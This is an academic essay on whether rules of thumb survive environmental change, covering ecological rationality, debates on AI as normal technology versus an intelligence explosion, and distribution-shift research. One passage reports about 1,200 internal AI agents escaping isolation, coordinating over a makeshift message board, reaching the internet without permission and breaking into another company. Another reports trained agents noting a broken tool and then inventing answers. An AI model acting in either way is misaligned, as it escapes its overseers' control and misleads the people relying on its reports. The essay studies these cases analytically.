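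Feldman described the two extremes in 1985. If a type of belief-forming process is so narrow that it contains a single belief, its reliability is either 100% or zero. If it is as broad as "using one's eyes", a careful look at noon and a glimpse in fog count as equally reliable. Michael Bishop replied in 2010 that rival theories of justification have the same problem, so it is no reason to abandon reliabilism for one of them. He may be right, but anyone deciding whether to trust a rule must still choose how to describe the method and, under ecological rationality, the environment as well.

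The gaze heuristic suggests a partial solution, which is to describe an environment by the features that a method's success depends on. The environment is then new for that method when one of those features has changed, however familiar or strange everything else looks. For the gaze heuristic, the Earth and the Moon are the same environment, but a rising ball and a falling ball are different ones, even on the same pitch. Neither Conee and Feldman nor Brighton and Todd put it this way, and the solution helps only where someone knows what the method's success depends on.

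### Four marks of drastic change

Marewski and Hoffrage (2021), in *The Winds of Change*, ask what happens to people who rely on heuristics when their whole world changes. Their example is Leaning-Bear, a fictional Lakota Sioux born in 1860. He grows up among buffalo hunters, fights at the Little Big Horn at 16, and by 30 is living on reservation land, where government agents watch him and rations have replaced buffalo meat. Marewski and Hoffrage pick out four features of the change:

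1. It is disruptive, with terrible consequences for his well-being.
2. It is abrupt and takes only a few years of his life.
3. It is thorough, and affects what he eats, which tools he uses, whom he knows and whose laws apply to him.
4. It leaves him deeply uncertain, because known regularities break down while the environment goes on changing.

In Leaning-Bear's old world, stealing horses from other tribes brought prestige, so a young man who imitated respected warriors did well. On the reservation, the same habit can get him punished for theft or lead him to drink because others drink. Leaning-Bear's story is invented, so it can illustrate the four marks but not test them.

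Only the last two marks bear directly on whether the old cues still work. Disruption concerns harm, and a change could ruin many rules of thumb while making people better off. A sudden cure for most cancers, for example, would make a life insurer's mortality tables wrong. Abruptness determines whether people have time to learn new rules. A large change is not always new. In Marewski and Hoffrage's account, the Plains looked very different in summer and winter, but the seasons came round regularly, and the Lakota knew where to be at what time of year for berries and game. Novelty also depends on the person, since settlers on the same land at the same time did not share Leaning-Bear's environment.

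Marewski and Hoffrage apply their framework to digital technology, focusing on worries about surveillance and social media, and deliberately discuss only the dangers. Applying the marks to transformative AI extends their analysis. Transformative AI would bring thorough change almost by definition. People disagree about whether the change would be abrupt, and whether it would be harmful may depend on what people do about it.

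A change in the natural environment shows more clearly how unevenly old rules fail. In *Rules of thumb, from Holocene to Anthropocene*, Kaaronen and colleagues (2023) reviewed traditional rules from many cultures to find which ones climate change and species loss put at risk. Many of these rules use one natural event as a cue for another. For example, Indigenous peoples of British Columbia take the growth of stinging nettles as a sign that the seaweed harvest is near. Since the late 1990s, the timing of the seaweed harvest of the Gitga'at, one of these peoples, has not matched the weather.

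Migration can suddenly have the same effect. In 1981 a group of Laotian refugees in Santa Rosa, California, ate poisonous mushrooms after using a test from home, in which boiled rice water is supposed to turn red if the mushrooms are poisonous. In Germany in 2015, refugees ate the destroying angel, a white mushroom that is one of the most poisonous in the world, after mistaking it for an edible kind they knew. Many Finnish foragers avoid that mistake with a rule against eating any white mushrooms, though the rule also excludes some good edible ones.

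Kaaronen and colleagues expect rules that depend on stable ecosystems to be at high risk. They think a rule such as "only pick mushrooms you can identify with certainty" is much more robust, and it does look so, since a forager who follows it does nothing in unfamiliar cases. But the refugees in Germany may well have felt certain. People acquire their sense of certainty in one environment and carry it into another, where a lookalike species can mislead them. Some rules are easier to repair. Builders in China kept building roofs by proportion but changed the ratio, making them steeper in cold periods, when heavy snow threatened to bring them down, and flatter in warm ones.

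Kaaronen and colleagues call their analysis tentative, and they had few case studies. But those cases show that a single change can leave one rule still working and make another deadly. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the climate of 2050 will be a new environment for each rule than to ask whether it will be new in general.

### Is AI a normal technology?

The best-known argument that AI does have precedents is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word does not mean minor. They describe today's AI as normal technology, predict that it will remain so for the foreseeable future, and argue that people should treat it that way.

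In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reduce their thesis to the causal claim that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it. They argue that a long chain of steps separates a new capability from its effects on society. Developers have to build a model and turn it into products, users have to learn to work with them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage can go only so fast. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think self-improving AI would be an exception, because an AI system that improves its own design does not remove the obstacles outside it.

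The opposing view starts from how developers make AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, among its authors, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It defines an intelligence explosion as a speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. AI systems that are good at AI research in effect add researchers. Those researchers produce better AI systems, which add more researchers in turn.

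Feedback of this kind has precedents. Chan and colleagues give the example of computer chips, which run the tools that engineers use to design better chips. They suggest that AI may differ in how much of the work it would do. As AI systems replace people in more research tasks, each advance speeds up a larger share of the process. The claim that AI lacks a precedent therefore depends on how large a share of the research AI does.

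Chan and colleagues use a number r, the returns to research effort, to measure whether the research workforce grows fast enough to make up for good ideas getting harder to find. Progress slows if r is below 1, stays at the same rate if r is 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. They cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

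Several things could prevent or slow an explosion. Experiments need computing power, and the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Training runs can also take three months or more, and some tasks may resist automation. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed, and write that the gains so far have not reached the threshold for an explosion. The estimates of r come from the history of AI, when people did nearly all the research, so the case for a break with the past depends on the relation they measure still holding after the break.

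Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, allows for milder results, in which self-improvement multiplies the speed of progress by some factor or quickly fades. In those cases, AI could automate its own research, which no technology has done before, and still produce a familiar kind of growth. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects a larger effect, with capabilities improving much faster within a year or two.

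Recent evidence counts against one part of the normal-technology case. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's own measurement, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. This doesn't overturn Narayanan and Kapoor's main thesis, which they had said would hold even if AI did come to improve itself. The evidence on deployment still favors their view. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that employment and wages for radiologists, who once seemed easy to replace, are still rising.

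Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise at deployment is harder to defend. In 2026, about 1,200 agents inside OpenAI were supposed to complete security tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated over a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. No customer was using the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that running agents inside a company is already a form of deployment, and that the failure was in outside controls, which they want people to strengthen. But that answer stretches "deployment" to cover much of what developers do before a release, and it shortens the long chain of steps that was supposed to give society time to react.

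A forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, objects that "normal" is the wrong name for a view that allows for systems that can replace people in much of what they do within a few decades. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a more substantial objection, that their argument jumps from gradual impacts to continuity with past technologies, and from there to normality. Impacts may be gradual only at first. This objection is sound against anyone who argues from gradualness alone, but Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons why adoption is slow, so their argument depends on whether those reasons will persist.

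Both sides could be right about different rules. A hospital manager who assumes that new tools take ten years to change a ward relies on how hospitals work. A regulator who assumes that next year's AI will be slightly better than this year's relies on how AI research works. Automated research could undermine the regulator's rule directly, but the manager's only indirectly. Chan and colleagues allow that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology in general by much, because experiments, supply chains and legal compliance take time. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to see beyond the period they describe. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but could not have predicted computers.

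### What "no guarantee" implies

Suppose an environment really is new for a method. Marewski and Hoffrage write that no heuristic guarantees good results, because a heuristic's success depends on the environment.

1. How well a method does depends on how its environment is structured.
2. The method's record comes from environments that people have already met.
3. A new environment may have a different structure.
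4. So the method may do badly in the new environment, however good its record.

The argument is valid and its premises are hard to deny. The first is the core of ecological rationality, the second is true by the definition of "new", and the third is only that something is possible. The conclusion is correspondingly weak, and it applies to every inference from past to future, including that bread will nourish us tomorrow.

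People often draw the stronger conclusion that the record gives no reason at all to expect success. This requires the further premise that either nothing the method's success depended on carries over, or nobody has any reason to think that anything does. Premise 3 is not enough, because a structure may have changed even if it has probably stayed the same.

Some arithmetic makes the difference plain. Let s be the probability that the structure a method relies on is still there. Let a be the method's accuracy if it is, and b its accuracy if it is not. Then

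expected accuracy = s · a + (1 − s) · b

We can set a to 71%, take-the-best's accuracy on the 20 data sets. If s is one half and the method is no better than guessing (50%) once the structure has gone, its expected accuracy is 60.5%. Past success gives some support whenever s is above 0, but it is a guarantee only when s is 1.

The method can also do worse than guessing, because a cue may reverse its meaning, as horse theft did when it began to bring punishment instead of honour. If a reversal would make the method wrong as often as it used to be right, b is 29%, and the expected accuracy exceeds 50% only if s is more than one half. When a reversal seems more likely than not, a good record is therefore a reason for caution. In either case, people must estimate s from what they know about the two environments, because the record contains no information about the new one.

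### No free lunch

A theorem in machine learning may seem to supply the missing premise. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when one averages over every possible truth. Let f be the target, meaning the true assignment of outcomes to cases, d the training data, and C the error rate on cases outside the training data. For any two methods A and B, and with answers that are simply right or wrong,

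Σ E(C | f, d, A) = Σ E(C | f, d, B)

where both sums run over all targets f with equal weight.

Suppose a learner uses three yes-or-no cues to predict a yes-or-no outcome. The cues allow eight profiles, and the learner has seen the outcomes of five. The other three outcomes can turn out in 2³ = 8 ways. Whatever the learner predicts, one of these ways makes all three predictions right, three make two right, three make one right, and one makes none right. The average is 1.5 out of 3, the same as for tossing a coin. This is true of any method, however well it did on the first five profiles. Wolpert showed that, on this average, always picking the method with the worst cross-validation score does no worse than picking the one with the best.

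The result depends on weighting all eight ways equally, which treats each unseen outcome as a fair coin toss, independent of the outcomes already seen. Even if all five known profiles follow the rule "yes whenever the first cue is present", the equal weights give the rule only an even chance of holding for the sixth. The theorem therefore shows what follows from assuming that past and future cases have nothing in common, but it doesn't show that the assumption is true.

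Wolpert concluded that a method succeeds only if it matches its target, which is close to Gigerenzer's view. He did not claim that the world looks like his uniform average over all possible relationships. Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald argued in 2021 that many learning methods need a model of the problem as an input, and that such methods can be justified relative to that model. Known environments are certainly far from the uniform average. Most of the relationships in Jagadish and colleagues' everyday problems were straight lines, which a draw from all possible relationships would almost never produce. This evidence about known environments refutes the claim that no method can be better than another, but it does not show which structure a new environment will have.

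### Facts that carry an inference

John Norton's material theory of induction, which he set out in 2003, explains why only some records of success carry over to new cases. Norton compares inferring that all bismuth melts at 271°C because some samples do with inferring that all wax melts at 91°C because some samples do. The inferences have the same form, but the first is excellent and the second is poor. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their melting point, whereas "wax" covers many different mixtures. Norton holds that facts about the subject, rather than a universal rule, license inductive inferences, and that each fact does so only within its own domain.

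One objection is that people know these facts by induction too, so each inference depends on another without end. Norton replies that the facts support one another in a large network rather than a single chain. Not everyone is satisfied with this as an answer to the philosophical problem of induction, but a practical decision requires only that people know the licensing fact better than they know the conclusion.

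Norton's theory suggests a test for the dispute over AI, although he did not write about that dispute. "General-purpose technologies take decades to spread, so AI will too" resembles the inference about wax, because those technologies have little in common beyond the label. The inference is stronger when someone names the cause of the delay, such as the years it takes to retrain staff and rewrite laws, and argues that the same cause would delay AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make this stronger kind of argument with their four stages. Their argument would be weaker if AI systems took over the retraining and rewriting themselves.

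### Comparing mechanisms

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), Daniel Steel examines how scientists extrapolate from a population they can study to one they cannot. He calls the central difficulty the extrapolator's circle. To know that rats are a good model for humans, a toxicologist must know that the two respond alike, but if she already knew how humans respond, she would not need to study rats.

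Steel's solution is to compare mechanisms only at the stages where they are likely to differ. Aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould, gives rats liver cancer but has little effect on mice. To find out which animal was the better guide to humans, researchers could compare how the livers of the three species process the poison, especially the step at which mouse enzymes make it harmless, without waiting for human cancers. Humans turned out to be closer to rats at that step. The comparison required some knowledge about humans, but much less than establishing the conclusion directly would have.

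The method needs a target that someone can examine. Toxicologists could put human liver tissue under a microscope, but a future in which AI systems do most AI research does not exist yet. Researchers can examine its early stages, which is one reason Chan and colleagues want developers to report how much of their research they have automated. They can also work from parts that will probably stay the same, such as human attention spans. The method does not remove the circle for stages that nobody can examine.

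Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim gave the problem a mathematical form in work that began in 2011. Suppose that researchers have run an experiment in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older. If age is the only relevant difference, the result for New York is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

Here do(x) means that people are given treatment x, y is the outcome, z is age, the sum runs over the age groups, and the asterisk marks New York. The formula weights the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population. If 80% of the young and 40% of the old recover, and 70% of people in Los Angeles are young, then 68% recover there. If only 40% of people in New York are young, 56% recover there.

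The calculation is easy, but justifying it takes work. Pearl and Bareinboim ask researchers to draw a diagram of what causes what and to mark every point at which the two places may differ. Rules then determine whether any formula can turn results from one place into an estimate for the other, and which formula to use. If z were a symptom that the treatment affects, the formula above would be wrong. If the places may differ in how the outcome comes about, no formula exists, and researchers need new data from New York. They have to base the diagram on knowledge of the subject, because data from Los Angeles cannot show what is different in New York.

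The same idea works for the accuracy of a heuristic, though this is an extension of what Pearl and Bareinboim did. Suppose a rule is right in 90% of familiar cases, and 60% of the cases in a new environment are of the familiar kind and work as they did before. Then the rule gets at least 54% of all cases right, even if it fails in every unfamiliar one, and at most 94%. The range is wide, and it narrows as the familiar share grows. For an environment in which no case is of a familiar kind, it runs from 0 to 100%. The familiar share itself is an estimate, and it depends on how finely someone describes the cases. (Changes in the mix of cases and changes in how outcomes come about are also two of the standard kinds of distribution shift in machine learning.)

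### Kind and wicked learning environments

In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where experience teaches the right lessons, from wicked ones, where it misleads. His best example of a wicked environment involves a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for detecting typhoid before patients had clear symptoms. The physician felt patients' tongues one after another without washing his hands, and his predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

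Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer made the distinction more precise in 2015 by separating the setting in which people learn something from the setting in which they use it. An environment is kind when the information in the two settings matches closely, and wicked when it does not. A bank has a mismatch if it judges all applicants by the repayment records of those it accepted, because it never saw whether the rejected ones would have repaid. Kindness therefore depends on both settings. The rice-water test may have worked well for the Laotian refugees while they used it where they had learned it, but it became dangerous in California, even though their knowledge of mushrooms had not changed.

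This also explains why long experience can make matters worse. Someone with thirty years of prompt and accurate feedback has good reason to be confident, but she can easily remain confident in environments that lack the conditions that justified her confidence. Whether to trust her judgment there depends on what she saw, what she never got to see, and whether her own actions produced the results she learned from.

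For people who learn to supervise AI systems, the setting in which they learn may be growing less like the one in which they will use their skills. They learn by checking the work of systems whose mistakes they can still recognise, and they will use what they learn on systems that do more of the work and do it faster. Chan and colleagues warn that as people take less part in AI research, they could lose both the opportunities and the expertise to find and fix problems. Supervisors would then get less feedback while the systems became less like the ones they had trained on.

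## Comparing a change of environment with distribution shift in machine learning

Machine learning researchers face a version of the supervisor's problem whenever someone trains a model on one set of cases and uses it on another. They call it distribution shift when the probabilities that govern the training cases differ from those that govern the cases the model is used on. Nobody can yet test how well today's rules of thumb will work in 2040, but researchers can test a model in a new environment now and count its mistakes. How much we can learn about human methods from those counts depends on how closely the two problems match.

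### Matching the terms

Most of the vocabulary translates directly.

| Ecological rationality | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| Environment | A probability distribution P over cases, each with features x and an outcome y |
| Cue | Feature |
| Heuristic | Learned rule h, which turns features into a prediction |
| Fit | Low expected error compared with rivals |
| Out-of-sample test | In-distribution test |
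| Out-of-population test | Out-of-distribution test |

With answers that are simply right or wrong, the expected error of a rule is the probability that it gets a randomly drawn case wrong:

err_P(h) = P(h(x) ≠ y)

If accuracy is the criterion, Brighton and Todd's statement that M outperforms M′ in E becomes err_P(M) < err_P(M′). Brighton (2020) makes this connection himself in *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality*, where he calls a model more ecologically rational than its rivals when it predicts with less error in a given task environment.

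A heuristic is less like a learned rule than the table suggests. Take-the-best is a procedure that gives a finished rule only after someone has worked out the order of the cues. A person who moves from Germany to Brazil could keep using the German cue order or apply the procedure again to learn a new order from Brazilian cities. Most experiments on distribution shift test the finished rule, with everything the model has learned held fixed. A procedure may still work after a change that makes every rule it has produced fail, as long as the new environment provides cases to learn from.

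### Covariate, label and concept shift

A distribution over cases has two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) describes how common each kind of case is, and P(y | x) describes how outcomes depend on the features. Under covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. Pearl and Bareinboim's example of moving from Los Angeles to New York fits this definition because the patients in New York were older, but people of a given age recovered at the same rate in both cities.

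The same distribution also factors into P(y) · P(x | y). Under label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose 90% of people with flu have a fever, and so do 10% of people without it. If 10% of patients have flu, half of the feverish patients have it. If 50% of patients have flu, 90% of the feverish ones do. The disease produces the same symptoms in both cases, but a doctor who still assumes that a feverish patient has a 50% chance of having flu will miss many cases.

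Under concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same features go with different outcomes than before. Brighton calls this predictive shift, and his example is banks that fail for new and unforeseen reasons after regulators change the rules. The stinging nettles of British Columbia are another example, if they still grow but no longer signal that the seaweed is ready.

These categories overlap, because the meaning of a fever changed in the flu example too. Knowing which part stays fixed is still useful, because someone can use that part to correct the rule. A doctor who learns that flu has become more common can recalculate what a fever means without examining any new patients. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a coarser division from the OoDBench+ benchmark. In diversity shift, new cases come from a region of the inputs that was missing in training. In correlation shift, misleading correlations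 from the training data weaken or reverse.

### One rule under three changes

Suppose a bank has a rule for predicting who will repay a loan. The rule is right for 90% of applicants with a credit history and 60% of those without one. If 80% of applicants have a credit history, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%.

If the mix reverses to 20% A and 80% B, accuracy falls to 66%. This is covariate shift. The bank can calculate the new accuracy before any of the new loans fall due, because it needs only the rule's old accuracy on each kind of case and the number of new applicants of each kind. It can also work out when to switch rules. If another rule is right in 80% of both A and B cases, it is 80% accurate under any mix, so the first rule is ecologically rational compared with it only while more than two-thirds of applicants are A cases. A method can therefore stop being ecologically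 rational even when every cue means what it did before.

If the mix stays at 80/20 but the rule's accuracy on B cases drops to 30%, overall accuracy falls from 84% to 78%. This is concept shift. The applications look the same as before, so the bank has to wait for repayments to detect the change. It would need roughly 150 of them before the fall amounted to two standard errors. If it suspected the B cases and checked only those, it would need about 11, so having a good idea of where a rule will fail can shorten the wait considerably.

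Finally, suppose that half of all applications are of a kind C that the bank has never seen, such as applications from firms run by AI agents. If the other half keeps the old mix, the rule is still right on 84% of that half. Its overall accuracy may therefore be anywhere from 42%, if it is wrong on every C case, to 92%, if it is right on every one, as in the partly familiar environment described earlier. The bank can see at once that the C cases are new, but it cannot tell from this whether the rule works on them.

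### A bound on error in the new environment

Shai Ben-David and colleagues put these possibilities into one inequality in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). Let S be the source environment, where a rule h was learned, and T the target environment, where someone wants to use it. Then

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The term err_S(h) is the rule's error in the old environment. The bank's was 16%, or 0.16.

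The divergence d(S, T) measures how different the inputs in S and T are, based on how often the available rules disagree with each other. For any two rules the learner could have chosen, the share of inputs on which they disagree may differ between S and T. The largest such difference for any pair is ½ d. When the bank's mix reverses, two rules that disagree about every B case and no A case go from disagreeing on 20% of applicants to 80%, so ½ d is 0.6.

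The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors in S and T that any single available rule could have. If λ is large, no available rule suits both environments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that making the inputs look more alike does not help in that case.

When B accuracy drops to 30%, only λ can account for the increase in error, because the inputs have not changed and d is therefore 0. The right answer must have changed in at least 30% of B cases, which is 6% of all cases, and any rule gets each of those wrong in one environment or the other. So λ is at least 0.06. If some available rule makes no other mistakes, the bound is 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.22, which equals the bank's new error. When the mix reverses, by contrast, the bound is at least 0.76, although the actual error is only 0.34.

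Estimating each of the three terms takes different evidence. The old error requires only old cases with known outcomes. The divergence also requires inputs from the new environment, but not outcomes. Researchers estimate it by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that the estimate is essentially that classifier's error. The easier the cases are to tell apart, the greater the divergence. Estimating λ requires outcomes from the new environment. If nobody has entered that environment, researchers can estimate only the old error.

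A better learning method does not remove this limit. Two target environments could contain the same inputs with opposite outcomes. A learner who has seen only the source must give the same answers in both, so she is wrong at least half the time in one of them. The no-free-lunch theorem is a similar result about all possible targets. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes one recent response, called testable learning, in which the learner also sees inputs from the target and may refuse to make predictions there. Such a learner resembles the forager who picks only mushrooms she can identify. But inputs alone can't show that an old kind of case now has a different outcome, so the learner may see no reason to refuse.

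*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) summarises the theory by saying that a rule generalises less well the larger the divergence and joint error are. This is slightly too strong, because the inequality only limits how large the error can be, and a rule may do well in an environment that looks very different. The divergence also depends on which rules the learner could have chosen. The 2020 survey gives an example in which the same two environments have very different divergences for two kinds of classifier. This supports the earlier conclusion that an environment is new only relative to a particular rule.

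### Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

The experiments closest to the AI case involve agents, here meaning language models that carry out tasks in several steps by acting and reading the results. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. They trained each agent in one of five environments and tested it in all five: a web shop, a search engine for answering questions, a crafting game, a simulated household, and a grid world in which the agent follows instructions.

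Agents gained between 15 and 79 points out of 100 in the environment where they had trained. In the other four environments, the smaller model gained an average of 3.3 points and the larger model 3.4. Agents coped much better with harder tasks in a familiar environment. When the larger model trained only on easy shopping tasks, its score on hard shopping tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5. So a test on harder tasks from the same environment would have greatly overestimated how well the agent would do elsewhere.

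Some agents got worse. After training in the grid world, the larger model's score in the web shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3. The grid world shows the agent a list of available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think that the agent came to depend on it. In terms of ecological rationality, which they don't use, the list works like a perfectly valid cue that is missing everywhere else. Training on the search engine instead raised the shop score to 47.1, apparently because the agent learned to write short queries rather than paste in the whole instruction.

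It is hard to guess which environments will prepare an agent for which others. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that environments helped more if they gave the agent plenty of information about the current state and demanded complicated planning, and that realism and similar wording were not the main factors. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared agents for a simulation of science tasks better than a more realistic household environment did.

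In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed one condition at a time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 6,050 examples of using software tools to look up places and do calculations, then tested it on 880 cases, some with altered conditions. In one test, a familiar tool kept its name, but its description now forbade using it. An agent trained to imitate correct demonstrations scored 50 points below the baseline from unchanged conditions, while the original model, without this training, lost 30. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained agent if it had more accuracy to lose, but it had clearly learned to rely on the tool's name.

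The agents did worst when they should have given up. When a necessary tool broke and there was no substitute, the agent trained on demonstrations refused to answer in only 0.2% of cases, compared with 12.2% for the original model. Agents trained by reinforcement learning often noted that the tool was unavailable and then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues suggest that this happened because every training problem had a solution, so the agents were never rewarded for stopping. Scores from the training environment could not reveal how the agents would behave in an environment where some problems have no solution.

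Adding altered cases to the training data repaired most of the damage. When they made up 30% of the data, the loss from the forbidden tool shrank to 4 points, and the agent refused 99.6% of the impossible tasks. But each kind of altered case mainly repaired its own kind of failure. Training on broken tools alone taught the agent to refuse impossible tasks, but the loss from the forbidden tool was still 39 points. Training on unexpected feedback alone reduced the losses from redirected tools to 3 points but raised refusals of impossible tasks to only 1.7%. Lv and colleagues designed the remedy after diagnosing these failures, so it works for changes that designers have thought of.

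These are small models, and larger ones may well transfer better. With a large model, though, it can be hard to tell whether an environment is new. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the supposedly different domains in standard image benchmarks for generalisation were not well separated. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, does well on these benchmarks without further training, but its training data may have included similar or identical images, so a high score could come from memory.

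### Earlier experiments with images

In the classic demonstration of distribution shift, published in 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new images. Logan Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2020 that most of this loss came from a statistical bias in how Recht's team had matched the difficulty of the new images to that of the old ones. After they corrected for it, only about 3.6 of 11.7 points remained unexplained. When an old rule is reported to have stopped working, the apparent change in the environment may therefore be partly a flaw in measurement.

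In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues named a common cause of such failures "shortcut learning". A shortcut is a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In their simplest example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons, but the training pictures always had stars in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network classified the shapes by position, so it failed when they moved. Another network, which detected pneumonia in X-rays, did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal marker on the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others.

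A shortcut is hard to distinguish from a good heuristic. Both rely on a highly valid cue and ignore other information, and both may beat more careful methods in the old environment. By Brighton and Todd's definition, the hospital marker could even be ecologically rational among the original hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it exposes a weakness in relying on demonstrated fit, because one can tell a shortcut from a good heuristic only in a case where the cue fails to predict the outcome.

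In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found more encouraging evidence. They compared many models on familiar and unfamiliar images, including satellite pictures and photographs of wild animals. The two scores were strongly correlated, so the models that did best on familiar images generally did best on unfamiliar ones too. The relationship was more precise than one would expect from theories such as Ben-David's. If it held generally, it would be good news for ecological rationality, because the best method in an old environment would usually still be the best in a new one, even if every method lost accuracy.

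The correlation between performance on familiar and unfamiliar cases does not hold everywhere. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificially corrupted images and for slides of tissue from different hospitals. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that mislabelled or otherwise noisy data, combined with irrelevant features, can make the correlation negative, so that models that do better on familiar cases do worse on unfamiliar ones. Shortcuts can have the same effect. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) points out that even a positive correlation between scores on two unfamiliar tests may mean little, because models that do well on familiar cases tend to do well on both. It therefore proposes measuring the correlation that remains after removing the effect of performance on familiar cases.

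Researchers have also designed many algorithms to cope with new environments. In DomainBed (2020), Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared 14 algorithms on seven image datasets under the same conditions. None was systematically better than ordinary training, which minimises error on all the available cases. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), most of the gains in earlier papers had come from inconsistent testing. On WILDS, a benchmark of ten real-world datasets, even methods that excelled on artificial tasks lost a lot of accuracy. These results give no sign of a general-purpose method for coping with change, which someone planning for transformative AI would need.

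### Do causes carry over better?

According to a well-known argument, rules based on causes should work better in new environments than rules based on correlations alone, because the mechanism that produces an outcome is likely to stay the same. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 tasks with real data about health, employment, education, benefits and politics. They used existing research to judge which features of each task were causes. In predicting diabetes, for instance, they counted education and past smoking as causes, and high blood pressure as an effect. They then trained about 42,000 models, some with all the features and some with only the causes, and tested them on different groups of people.

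Models that used all the features did best in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, on both new and familiar groups. In seven tasks, models limited to clear causes did little more than predict the most common outcome. Adding effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure when predicting diabetes, improved the causal models in all five tasks that had such features. Special causal learning algorithms did no better than standard training on a broader set of possible causes.

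Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that many of the supposed causes were among the least stable features. Nastl and Hardt counted place of birth as a cause of income, but its relationship to income varied greatly from place to place. A true causal relationship should not vary like this, so either the labels were wrong or unmeasured factors were affecting the relationship. Many of the other features were stable, which would explain why including them helped.

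Machlanski and colleagues also constructed a case in which the causal rule wins. They generated outcomes from

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is a cause, r is a set of non-causal features, and s is 1 in training. Suppose that b·r has mean zero and variance V, that it is unrelated to x, and that the noise has variance 1. Once the environment has changed s, a rule that learned to use all the features has an expected squared error of 1 + (1 − s)²V, while a rule that uses only x has an error of 1 + s²V. With s still at 1, the full rule has the lower error, 1 against 1 + V. If s flips to −1, the full rule's error is 1 + 4V and the causal rule's is still 1 + V. They break even at s = ½. So under these assumptions the causal rule wins only after the other features have lost more than half their predictive strength.

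This also fits Nastl and Hardt's view that their results do not contradict the theory, which guarantees good performance in the worst case but not in ordinary ones. The changes of environment they tested were mild compared with what people expect of transformative AI, so causal rules might do better under those larger changes. But the guarantee holds only if all the causes have been identified and measured, which Nastl and Hardt could not do even for diabetes, a heavily researched disease. Their result is a reason to be wary of discarding useful cues because of a causal story, but it does not count against using knowledge of causes to check whether a method still works, as one would before using the gaze heuristic on the Moon.

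### Where the parallel breaks down

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers knew what the features were. Teppo Felin and Jan Koenderink criticise ecological rationality for likewise assuming that the cues are known. In *A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness* (2022), they point out that participants in the German cities task receive a list of cues, whereas real environments contain indefinitely many possible cues. Somebody first has to notice that one of them matters, and people notice things when they are looking for something in particular. On this view, working out what to look for is a large part of reasoning well, and a theory that starts with a list of cues leaves it out. Gigerenzer's supporters could reply that search heuristics address part of this problem, but take-the-best searches through cues that someone has already named.

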